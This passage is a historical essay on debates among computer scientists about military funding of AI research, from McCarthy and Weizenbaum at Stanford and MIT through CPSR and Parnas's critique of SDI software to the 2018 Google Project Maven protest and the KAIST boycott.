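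On 20 April 1972, during heavy American bombing of North Vietnam, a campus political group and the student government invited McCarthy to a discussion of war-related work at Stanford. In their letter, which Searson quotes, they doubted that the university depended on defence money and claimed that the bombing damaged the integrity of both the government and the university. McCarthy answered that he would attend and "defend the propriety of the Artificial Intelligence Project", provided the format allowed it.

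Searson reads this as McCarthy being defensive to protect his budget. One sentence is not much evidence of motive, and McCarthy later gave other reasons for supporting defence research. But calling a project "proper" is a moral claim about accepting the money, and that claim could hold even if the project had a military use.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the two descriptions

The Mansfield Amendment, part of the military authorization act for fiscal year 1970, barred the Defense Department from spending the act's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Many Americans worried that the military dominated academic science, and the amendment was meant to narrow the research the department could fund. Because every project that kept its funding now needed a stated military use, it became difficult to say that defence-funded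 research had no military purpose.

According to Feigenbaum, he and his colleagues then tried to explain how their work would help the armed forces, although everything they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". ARPA's staff found these explanations silly and wrote their own, which they attached to the proposals for senior officials to read. The laboratories never saw this text. Students eventually obtained some of it under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy about the work it attributed to him, which he said he had never heard of.

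A group of Stanford students and researchers had meanwhile examined the whole university's contracts in the same way. A summary in the journal *Science*, *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974), put the value of the 96 research contracts at $12.6 million and that of the 15 development contracts at $1.5 million. For each contract, the group compared the professor's description with the one the Defense Department had filed. The Army had recorded one study, of disordered semiconductors, as useful for night-viewing devices, but the professor in charge insisted that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. Asked about the discrepancy, the Army Research Office's chief scientist said that basic research, like beauty, was in the eye of the beholder.

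The department explained that its brochures did not ask professors to describe the military relevance of their proposals, so the professors left it out and officials added it. The department had chosen not to ask. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, said that requiring scientists to state military uses might drive away top talent. The professors therefore probably believed sincerely that they were doing neutral science, and the Pentagon had a practical interest in preserving that belief.

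Glantz and Albers concluded that each project followed normal standards of scientific objectivity, but that the availability of money biased the choice of projects. This finding is compatible with the value-free ideal, since even Weber accepted that values influence the choice of what to study. It undermines the popular defence that the Pentagon simply supported good science for its own sake. Proposals to the Army, Navy and Air Force research offices had to pass separate reviews for scientific merit and military relevance, and between four and ten proposals competed for each award.

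This evidence applies less well to AI. ARPA's computing office gave its money to a small circle without formal competitive review, so there was no second panel to check for relevance. But in 1964 Licklider had already given a military reason for supporting AI, so the reasons officials wrote down after 1969 were not entirely invented. The argument about who is using whom has continued. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the Defense Department's grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, especially those addressed to AI researchers, and calls such funding a form of enlistment.

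### Did the money become short-range?

McCarthy remembered a change of attitude at ARPA from about 1970, when officials began to ask what his laboratory would do for them in the next two years. Feigenbaum remembered it too, more bitterly, and called the period before the Mansfield Amendment "Eden". In his account, ARPA's director, Steve Lukasik, wanted to know what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum spent what felt like endless hours writing a long defense of the field. Its strongest example was his own program DENDRAL, which worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements as well as human specialists could.

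ARPA's funding for AI seems to have been fairly steady. Feigenbaum recalled a speech, probably in 1972, in which Lukasik drew the usual life of an ARPA project as a curve that fell to zero after five years. He then drew a horizontal line for AI and called it his long-term investment. Feigenbaum could remember only small cuts or none even under George Heilmeier, a later director who was harsh on AI. The National Research Council similarly concluded that ARPA's AI money for the main university laboratories "did not cease or even diminish much," although officials demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. McCarthy told Aspray that ARPA's official doctrines had fluctuated much more than the work it supported, and his laboratory never gave up robotics.

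All of these witnesses come from the best-connected laboratories, and Feigenbaum was recalling events from nearly twenty years earlier. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey, suffered much more when ARPA lost interest in robotics, and McCarthy thought its work had been "clobbered". Funding for the favoured laboratories probably remained steady while the paperwork around it became openly military, well before the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 tied AI funding to particular weapons projects.

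The controversy does not seem to have put people off the field. Haigh found that the ACM's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership is only a rough measure of recruitment, because many members had nothing to do with ARPA, and nobody counted the students who stayed away from AI because of its military funding.

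### Weizenbaum and his colleagues

The most sustained attack on the field's professed neutrality came from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had escaped Nazi Germany as a boy. He was famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. People's reactions to it disturbed him and led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it he accused scientists who "prattle on about 'knowledge for its own sake'" of using the slogan to serve themselves. Weizenbaum accepted that computers might become very intelligent, but he argued that even then there were things they ought not to do, and that researchers were responsible for deciding what those were.

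Joseph Weizenbaum offered two tests for work that researchers should refuse, which the education writer Stephen Downes has summarized. The first rules out work that any civilized person would find disgusting to contemplate, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second rules out work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which ARPA was paying for. He wrote that the speech project's main sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield".

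Another of Weizenbaum's examples concerned the technical-expertise argument. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. The University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* use this to illustrate what Weizenbaum called the imperialism of instrumental reason. A purely technical objection to one weapon can become a recommendation for another, and Denning's later rule for the ACM would not have prevented this.

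McCarthy circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two men argued by email in April 1976. McCarthy had traced some of the book's style and political assumptions to the New Left. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum compared this to the way people had once used the word "commie". He also wrote that he considered the Defense Department bad on the whole, and he put "Defense" in quotation marks.

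In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) refused to withdraw the political point because he wanted "specifically to defend the Defense Department", and he thought the estrangement of scientists from defence had hurt the country. His parents had raised him as a communist, and he visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s before he moved to the right. Whatever he had meant by "propriety" four years earlier, he was not claiming to be politically neutral in 1976.

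McCarthy proposed a debate at MIT and suggested leaving out the question of whether the Defense Department was good or bad. One question he wanted to keep was whether ARPA's speech research was immoral. Weizenbaum objected to that research partly because of who wanted it and what for, so leaving out the department would have settled part of the argument in advance by treating the research as a neutral tool. McCarthy was on stronger ground when he complained that Weizenbaum's book used the department to discredit ideas by association, and several of Weizenbaum's objections, such as the one to computer psychotherapy, had nothing to do with the military.

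McCarthy also asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure that his work was not obscene, a practical question that Weizenbaum never answered well. McCarthy worried that vague standards would attract people eager to enforce them, and he thought scientists had reason to fear what Senator Edward Kennedy might do after reading the book. Weizenbaum replied to an earlier version of this objection that people do not need experts to tell them what is moral. That answer is fine for people deciding about their own jobs, whom most of his book addresses, but it does not much help a university or funding agency that has to apply the same rule to everyone. Downes, who sympathizes with the idea of moral limits on science, also finds the two tests weak.

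Other colleagues were less combative. Ben Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, told McCarthy in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that his review was very well done, but he also listed what he considered the book's good points. He thought the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers had obscured important concerns. Buchanan, at Stanford, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even readers who already knew about computers could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Weizenbaum's tone probably lost him some of the readers most able to act on his argument.

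The exchanges were no gentler in 1983, when Weizenbaum reviewed a book by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck and quoted passages from it with other words substituted for the technology. In their reply in the New York Review of Books, the two pretended to be flattered that he had compared mere authors with Goebbels and Stalin. They suggested that he try the same trick with reading and writing, since the written word had also made a great deal of wickedness possible. This tool argument is a fair reply to a general suspicion of computers, but it does not answer a complaint about a particular project with a particular customer.

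By then Weizenbaum was concentrating on weapons. In 1985 he told MIT's student newspaper, in Diana ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, that the computer was the "beating heart" of virtually every modern military system except the foot soldier. His 1986 talk "Not Without Us" addressed computer professionals on the premise that such weapons depended on their cooperation. In *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022), which republishes part of the talk, Weizenbaum says that his colleagues hid the real purposes of their work behind harmless stories, and that AI researchers were especially fond of euphemism, speaking of computers that see, decide and understand. The two sets of descriptions of Stanford's contracts illustrate his complaint. He asked his colleagues to describe their work in the simplest words they could.

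McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) concerned missile defence, the programme from which Parnas had resigned in 1985. McCarthy wrote that the research made nuclear war less likely and would increase the number of survivors if one happened. He argued that the danger would grow if Weizenbaum made converts. He thought most Americans probably agreed with him, and that moral criticism of the researchers was unwarranted until Weizenbaum addressed this view.

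The appeal to public opinion is weak, because a majority can be wrong about nuclear strategy. But McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum owed his colleagues an answer on deterrence, because many of them took defence money in the sincere belief that it made war less likely. McCarthy's case did not depend on his knowledge of AI. He wrote that he did not know how useful AI would be to missile defence and that, given its state at the time, he hoped it was not vital.

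## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and missile defence, 1981–1992

In 1981 a few researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) set up a mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computer network for defending the United States against Soviet bombers. Stanford researchers and graduate students joined the discussion, and in the summer of 1982 the members named the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) covers CPSR's first decade, using archives and interviews with seven leading members.

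PARC was a good place to start such a group, because some computer scientists took jobs there to avoid asking DARPA for money. Elsewhere, military money was coming back. The Pentagon's spending on basic research had grown by about 8 percent a year after inflation since the mid-1970s, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), and Congress had long since weakened the Mansfield Amendment. The founders of CPSR modelled its local chapters and much of its approach on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. CPSR also had a link to the Vietnam protests through the Stanford AI researcher Terry Winograd, who had belonged to Computer People for Peace.

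### Moral aims, technical arguments

CPSR's members did not claim to be neutral about nuclear weapons. In their founding statement they deplored the use of their skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". But they disagreed about how to argue in public. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC who studied how people use computers, often led discussions about whether to call military computing wrong or only to argue that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computers. Members could discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare" at local meetings, but in public they would comment on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

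Arguing from technical expertise let CPSR members with different politics work together, since they could disagree about disarmament and still agree that a computer was unreliable. It also gave them authority, because they were criticising their own profession's products and putting contracts at risk. Peter Denning had proposed a similar rule to limit the ACM's politics, that the society speak where its expertise was useful, whereas CPSR's members accepted much the same limit to pursue a political aim.

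They also published guidelines that made education their main work and barred them from introducing or lobbying for specific bills. Finn and DuPont treat this as a condition of the group's non-profit status. American tax law limits lobbying by charities but does not forbid it, so the group could change the policy later.

Technical language only partly protected CPSR members. The organizers of a major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost research opportunities. PARC's managers neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it.

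### The two initiatives

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research on defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars. That October DARPA published its plan for a separate programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, to spend $600 million over five years building AI for the armed forces. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" and the Navy a system for managing battles.

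People who ran Strategic Computing have insisted that it had nothing to do with Star Wars, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. But DARPA's planners had cited defence against nuclear missiles as a task that would require almost complete reliance on automated systems.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted that passage in a critique of the plan in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985. Edmund Berkeley's magazine, by then called *Computers and People*, reprinted the critique that year in the same issue as his parable of the locksmith. The three wrote that they did not object to military projects as such. They objected that designers cannot anticipate every situation, and that computers may react badly to those the designers missed. American warning systems had already given false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and an operator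 who mounted a training tape on the wrong drive. People with common sense had always had time to step in, but faster automated systems would leave them less time. The three also quoted a Senate hearing in which a senator supposed that the president might make a mistake, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

One of their claims, that expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) lacked the common sense of a small child, was bound to become outdated. They ended by calling the arms race "a profoundly human political problem". Readers could accept all their points about false alarms and still reject that conclusion, since the unreliability of computers does not show that the arms race is a political problem.

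### Why nobody could trust the software

David Parnas gave the fullest version of the technical-expertise argument in the essays he sent with his resignation from the Pentagon's panel on computing for missile defence. He first explained why large programs contain errors. In a bridge or an amplifier, small changes in the input cause small changes in the result, so engineers can test some conditions and infer what happens between them. In computer hardware, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the result, but the hardware consists of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has neither this continuity nor this repetition. A program that depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of those conditions, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

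Programmers therefore find many of their errors by using the program. Parnas wrote that companies release software when the rate of new errors has fallen to an acceptable level, not when they know it is correct. The armed forces did the same. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

The builders of a missile shield could not test it under realistic conditions before the attack it was meant to stop, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. The attacker would choose the decoys and could change the missiles' behaviour on the day. The attack would destroy some of the shield's sensors and computers. Engineers can build systems that survive partial failures if the failures are rare, independent and of familiar kinds, but an enemy would try to cause many unfamiliar failures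 at once.

Parnas then considered whether better methods could replace experience. Since the late 1970s he had been helping the Navy rebuild a real-time program with the best techniques from universities. The project should have taken two to four years but was still running in 1985. The techniques reduced errors but did not remove the need for testing, and they worked best when engineers had built something similar before. He expected little from expert systems because they depend on human experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

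Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, though proof tools have since become far more powerful, which weakens this objection. His other objection applies to programs of any size. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a complete specification for an attack whose details the enemy would decide.

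He concluded that Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. This is strictly a conclusion about trust, since the shield might work the first time but nobody could know that beforehand. He also told reporters that Star Wars research was "going to fail", a prediction his argument supports less well.

In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) extended the argument from software to policy. He argued that a shield nobody trusted would not let the United States abandon deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind, and so would not achieve Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons. This conclusion depends on a premise about the shield's purpose, which computer science cannot supply.

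### Parnas leaves the panel

The Pentagon's SDI office invited Parnas to join the panel in May 1985, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have quit after the SDI office hired him. He had consulted for the Navy for more than a decade and held secret clearances, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military.

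CPSR sold copies of Parnas's essays through its newsletter, although he did not share all its objections. Many of its members opposed nuclear weapons in general and worried about military control of computing research. Parnas wrote that he had never objected to defence efforts or defence-sponsored research, and that his conclusions came from features specific to the missile defence system.

Even so, Parnas did not keep entirely to technical matters. His last essay concerned people who told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. He admitted that this subject was "not computer science". He asked whether it was honest to take money that the public had granted in the hope of a working shield, and said he was no expert on moral questions and had no answer. But a few paragraphs later he made the reasonable moral judgement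 that nothing justified "continuing with the pretense". He also thought Pentagon officials wasted research money because most of them could not judge the work they bought.

His resignation brought his objections to the attention of the White House and Congress. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985) lists his letter and essays among the papers of Jack Matlock, a White House adviser on Soviet affairs. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he told a congressional committee in December that the country could not trust the software. Neither the letter's presence in Matlock's papers nor the testimony is evidence that he changed policy, and the programme went on to cost $22 billion over eight years.

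To his surprise, he also kept his military contracts. In Peace Magazine's *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he no longer wanted any from the United States, whose forces he did not consider "a force for security in the world". He now argued that even research on SDI was dangerous because it would lead other countries to build more nuclear weapons. He credited SDI with opening the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself", which suggests that most of these political views came after the resignation. That year CPSR gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award, named after the mathematician who had refused to help with missiles in 1947.

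### The case that it could work

John McCarthy thought the critics were passing off politics as computer science. In July 1985 he drafted notes called *Computing for SDI*, which end with the addresses of two members of Congress. He argued that no law of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable, and that programmers already used simulations and proofs about parts of a program to prepare for emergencies too dangerous to stage. His best example was AT&T's telephone switching software, which worked when the company turned it on without having tested it end to end. He also wrote that even an imperfect shield could deter an attack.

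McCarthy was right that Parnas had not derived his conclusion from a theorem. Parnas had relied on experience, which can be a poor guide to what a large, well-funded project can do. McCarthy's telephone example is less persuasive, because callers were not trying to defeat AT&T's switches and engineers could go on correcting the program for years. He also seems to have been unsure of the program's size. In July he put it at about ten million instructions, and in August, in a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), at close to 50 million lines of code.

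In the August draft he accused his colleagues of exaggerating their expertise "to support the anti-SDI cause". In December, in a second draft also called *Statement on SDI* (1985), he proposed settling the matter by finding out what share of past system failures, delays and cost overruns had come from software. Such a survey would have been better evidence than either side's impressions, but still an imperfect guide, because engineers could not test SDI as they had been able to test past projects.

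The July notes contain both a call for "professional detachment" and praise for the effort to end mutually assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other. One of the corrections at the end is to delete the words "to end MAD". McCarthy's side, like CPSR, was removing its politics from a technical argument.

The Eastport Study Group finished its work without Parnas, and in December 1985 its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that engineers could build the necessary software with technology developed over the next several years. But the group's members called battle management the most important problem in strategic defence and accepted that software was approaching firm limits of complexity and reliability. They proposed to design around those limits by having the weapons work in loosely coordinated groups, so that engineers could test a few groups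 and infer how the whole system would perform. This answers part of Parnas's argument about testing, but not the part about an enemy who changes tactics during an attack.

The panel also lowered the target, expecting early versions to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, but not to be nearly perfect. A shield that stopped 95 percent of 5,000 warheads would let 250 through. That would be catastrophic for anyone relying on it for safety, but the shield might still discourage an attacker.

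The confidence a shield requires therefore depends on the policy behind it, as Richard Rudner's argument about the consequences of mistakes implies. A country that gave up its own missiles would need near certainty, but one that kept them could accept much less, unless the shield provoked its rival into building more weapons. Parnas and the panel disagreed partly about software and partly about that choice of policy. Parnas also pointed out that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

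The dispute continued when Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum took part in a public debate at MIT, which CPSR's Boston chapter recorded on video. Bowyer (2002) built a course module around the debate that sets Parnas's argument against that of Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist on the panel, who held that trustworthy software was possible.

### Researchers who wanted the money

Strategic Computing had broader support among computer scientists than missile defence did, including at PARC. In *Strategic computing at DARPA*, Mark Stefik of PARC judged the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled but "basically sound". Supporters thought it could change computing research for generations. Finn and DuPont write that DARPA's managers had included the three weapons projects to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. Researchers could therefore tell themselves that the underlying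 research was the real purpose, much as ARPA's contractors had in the 1960s.

Military funding gave AI researchers an incentive to do defence work. The journalist David Beers (1987) reported in a feature on Silicon Valley that DARPA gave AI researchers $20 million to $25 million a year in the early 1980s. By 1987 military funding for AI was on course to pass $170 million, while the National Science Foundation had about $6 million for the field. Brian McCune, whose company Advanced Decision Systems worked on both initiatives, was not claiming that the work was neutral when he told Beers that defence applications were "the hardest, most stimulating of all".

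An official at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment said that many AI designers could no longer get funding for long-term research and had to work on short-term military projects. Suchman, who had always refused military money on principle, found herself on a project that DARPA partly funded, which troubled her even though the project had no immediate military use. Strategic Computing's goals kept changing, and after about 1990 the government absorbed it into a programme on supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

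Some companies accommodated objectors but didn't want their customers to know. The charter of Teknowledge, a Palo Alto AI firm, had a "peace clause" under which managers would discuss weapons contracts openly and nobody had to work on one. Pierre Blais, a Vietnam veteran who had left intelligence contracting, joined partly because of it. He told Beers that someone at the firm had warned him not to mention the clause to outsiders, or the company would lose government contracts. The company later fired him for poor performance, which he did not dispute.

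CPSR seems to have benefited from this unease. Its executive director, Gary Chapman, said that AI specialists made up a disproportionate share of new members in its 280-member Palo Alto chapter. But in *Computing, research, and war*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, complained that colleagues who studied the field's social effects had trouble finding jobs or winning promotion. They asked only that people discuss military money openly, not that anyone refuse it.

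### Civil liberties and a Washington office

CPSR peaked in 1988–89, with about 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. Then the Cold War ended, foundation grants dried up and many founders became less active. By 1991 it had 2,100 members, and at times its leaders feared they could not pay the staff.

The new Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) rescued CPSR in 1990 with a gift of $275,000, the largest in CPSR's history, reserved for work on civil liberties online. The EFF's founders were the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the programmer John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. CPSR's newsletter had first covered online civil liberties in the mid-1980s, partly because its editors wanted more variety. Now Barlow's writing and the EFF's mission statement filled nearly a whole issue. Marc Rotenberg ran CPSR's Washington office, which soon lobbied officials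 directly.

Several founders raised objections before a leadership retreat in February 1991. Winograd wrote that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". Ornstein saw no way to argue that CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of these questions. Suchman had long felt that members used both "drift" and "development" to describe the same change. The founders had used their technical expertise for a moral end, and some of them now thought the group could legitimately speak only within that expertise.

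Winograd suggested splitting the organization into a civil liberties group and a "left-wing computer-professional community". His label implies that the early group had recognisable politics, although it never required members to share them.

Finn and DuPont argue that lobbying made CPSR effective and changed what it stood for, from scepticism about computers to faith in good uses of them. The evidence for its influence is mixed. The clearest lobbying success was a campaign that forced Sematech, a semiconductor consortium with Pentagon funding, to consult environmental groups and unions. Rotenberg also gave Vice President Gore a report on the planned national computer network, but that is evidence of access more than of influence.

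CPSR won one of its most important victories before the gift, using its old methods. In 1988 its members criticised the FBI's plans to expand its national crime database on grounds of privacy and reliability, warning that bad records could lead police to the wrong people. Finn and DuPont write in one place that the FBI then dropped the whole system. In a note, however, they quote CPSR's president making the smaller and more plausible claim that the FBI dropped a feature for tracking people, including some who had not been charged with a crime, and that CPSR's report received public credit for that decision.

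Finn and DuPont have better evidence that CPSR's purpose changed, since both the newsletters and the founders' letters show it. But lobbying was probably not the only cause. The gift paid for one subject, the Cold War had ended, and new members had new interests. Lobbying also cannot explain much of the loss of members, because that began after 1989, when the nuclear threat that had brought people in was receding. In 1994 Rotenberg took charge of the new Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR had helped to launch. CPSR continued with fewer members until 2013.

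### When the weapon works

Nobody built Reagan's missile shield, so Parnas's prediction was never tested in battle. If engineers had found a way to make the shield trustworthy, the people who had used his argument would have had to explain their other objections, and they would have disagreed. Parnas told Peace Magazine that he could imagine good weapons, precise enough to use against armed forces without hurting anyone else, preferably in the hands of an international police force. He thought better engineering could make some weapons more acceptable. Suchman would still have objected to a weapon that worked, because she thought the United States was spending far more on defence than it needed while neglecting human services.

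The strongest step in Parnas's argument does not apply to the self-driving vehicles of the Strategic Computing projects, because an army can test such a vehicle on a range as often as it likes and repair it afterwards. Chapman showed Beers a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger, a small armed vehicle from the defence company Grumman, and warned that such machines would remove people from the decision to kill. That objection would apply however accurate the machines were. Grumman's representatives said that a human monitor could override the vehicle. Chapman also believed that the Geneva Conventions already banned "killer robots", and he hoped to take the case to the United Nations and the World Court.

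A 26-year-old engineer at another AI company wanted his employer to tell all staff about Pentagon proposals before submitting them. He told Beers that he and his colleagues could waste their lives on systems that "at best will not be used" and at worst would be used and add to the misery of the world.

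## The Google protest over Project Maven and what followed, 2018–2025

Google's staff learned of a Pentagon contract only after their managers had signed it, which is what that young engineer had wanted to prevent. In early 2018 word spread on an internal mailing list that the company was helping the Defense Department analyse drone footage. About a week later, on 6 March, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made the work public.

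### What Google supplied

Bob Work, then the deputy defence secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work's team wanted machine learning software to find objects in it. The team first focused on 38 classes of objects, according to a Defense Department release quoted by 9to5Google. The software labelled what it recognised, and a human analyst then interpreted the labels. Google signed its contract in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018).

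In its first public account of its part, Google described a limited role. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* quotes a spokeswoman who said the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its toolkit for building machine learning systems. She said the data were unclassified, people would review the images the software picked out, and the work was "for non-offensive uses only". Google also pointed out that TensorFlow was open source, so anyone could download it.

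The remark about open source is a version of the tool argument, because it presents Google as the maker of a general product that the Pentagon could have obtained without asking. The promise of non-offensive use doesn't fit that argument, because a company that thought only users were responsible for what they did with its product would have no reason to make such a promise.

Both parts of Google's account were open to doubt. The EFF noted in April that the employees' protest letter implied that Google was also lending the Pentagon its engineers and expertise. The EFF concluded from the public record that the software would flag people or objects for review and that missile strikes on some of them would follow. Labeling a vehicle injures nobody, but it can be an early step in a process that ends with a strike, so whether Google's work was "non-offensive" depended on how much of that process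 one counted.

In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, discussed publicity for the contract with the head of defence sales. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, according to Business Insider. Her email is evidence of how Google wanted to present the contract, but much weaker evidence of what its engineers were doing. Li knew what the contract was for. At Stanford in the 1970s, by contrast, Pentagon officials wrote the military descriptions of the work and the professors wrote the harmless ones, often in good faith.

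### The employees' letter

In early April 2018 the New York Times published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed by about 3,100 employees, a number that later passed 4,000. The extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) begin, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

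Google's employees rejected the tool argument: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." In the extracts they do not claim that the software would fail, so they were not arguing from technical expertise either. They began with the moral objection, whereas CPSR's members in the 1980s had kept theirs for local meetings and argued in public about reliability.

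The employees also warned that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. Managers who did not share their view of war could still have these commercial concerns.

The letter included no figures to support the warning, and few resignations followed. By mid-May about a dozen people were leaving over Maven, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Gray (2018) in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Some had ethical objections, and others complained that managers had not been open with them. One said they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company was treating people's concerns. Three weeks later Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "dozens" had resigned, but the smaller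 number is closer to the original reporting. A dozen departures could not show that Google was losing recruits, and nobody seems to have counted how many people declined to apply. Later surveys asked AI professionals directly about defence work.

### The researchers' letter

In May, outside academics supported the employees in an open letter to Google's leaders, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. Lucy Suchman, a leading member of CPSR in the 1980s, co-wrote it. Severo Ornstein, Terry Winograd and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. One signatory gave his job as an intelligence analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

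The academics connected Maven to targeted killing. They cited reports that special operations forces in the Middle East had tried the software on video from a small surveillance drone, and that the Pentagon planned to extend it to Predators and Reapers. Some American strikes had targeted people because of patterns of behaviour seen from the air, without knowing of anything they had done. The academics wrote that such problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". By 2018 Suchman was making the moral case in public, and in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* she said she feared more "profiling and guilt by association".

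The academics were less convincing when they predicted where Maven would lead. They expected commanders to trust the software and reduce human review, and wrote that the world was "just a short step away" from drones that kill without supervision. Such drones would have required new engineering and permission from the armed forces. Hsu pointed out in *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* that Maven's goals were not directly tied to autonomous weapons.

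One of their objections did resemble a claim to neutrality. They argued that Google held personal data on people all over the world and that its responsibilities should match the range of its users, so it should not ally itself with "one country's military". This is neutrality between states, which none of the five claims made in earlier disputes covers. A company with users everywhere has a commercial reason to want it, but a company based in the United States and subject to American law will find it hard to maintain.

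### The boycott of KAIST

That spring another group of researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. On 20 February KAIST had opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and Korean press reports said that the centre would help to develop autonomous weapons. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

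More than fifty researchers from thirty countries signed the letter, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Benjamin Kuipers, who had taken part in the 1976 argument over Weizenbaum's book. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized it, and its web page opens with a notice that it does not represent any official position of his university. This is consistent with the Kalven committee's view that individual professors, rather than their universities, should take political positions.

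KAIST denied any plan to build such weapons as soon as Times Higher Education asked about it (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018). Its president gave public assurances, and by 9 April, five days after the letter's planned release, the researchers had called off the boycott. They got what they had asked for, but KAIST gave up little, since by its own account it had never meant to do the work. The boycott would have affected about sixty AI professors at KAIST, whether or not they were involved with the centre.

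Walsh and his colleagues had asked for much less than Google's employees did. Walsh thought AI had legitimate military uses, such as robots that clear mines. The signatories of the KAIST letter disagreed about military work on AI more broadly. Bengio told Hsu that it would be "a serious mistake for Google to do military contracts", while Russell thought that reconnaissance, logistics and missile defence could be ethical uses of AI.

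### What Google gave up

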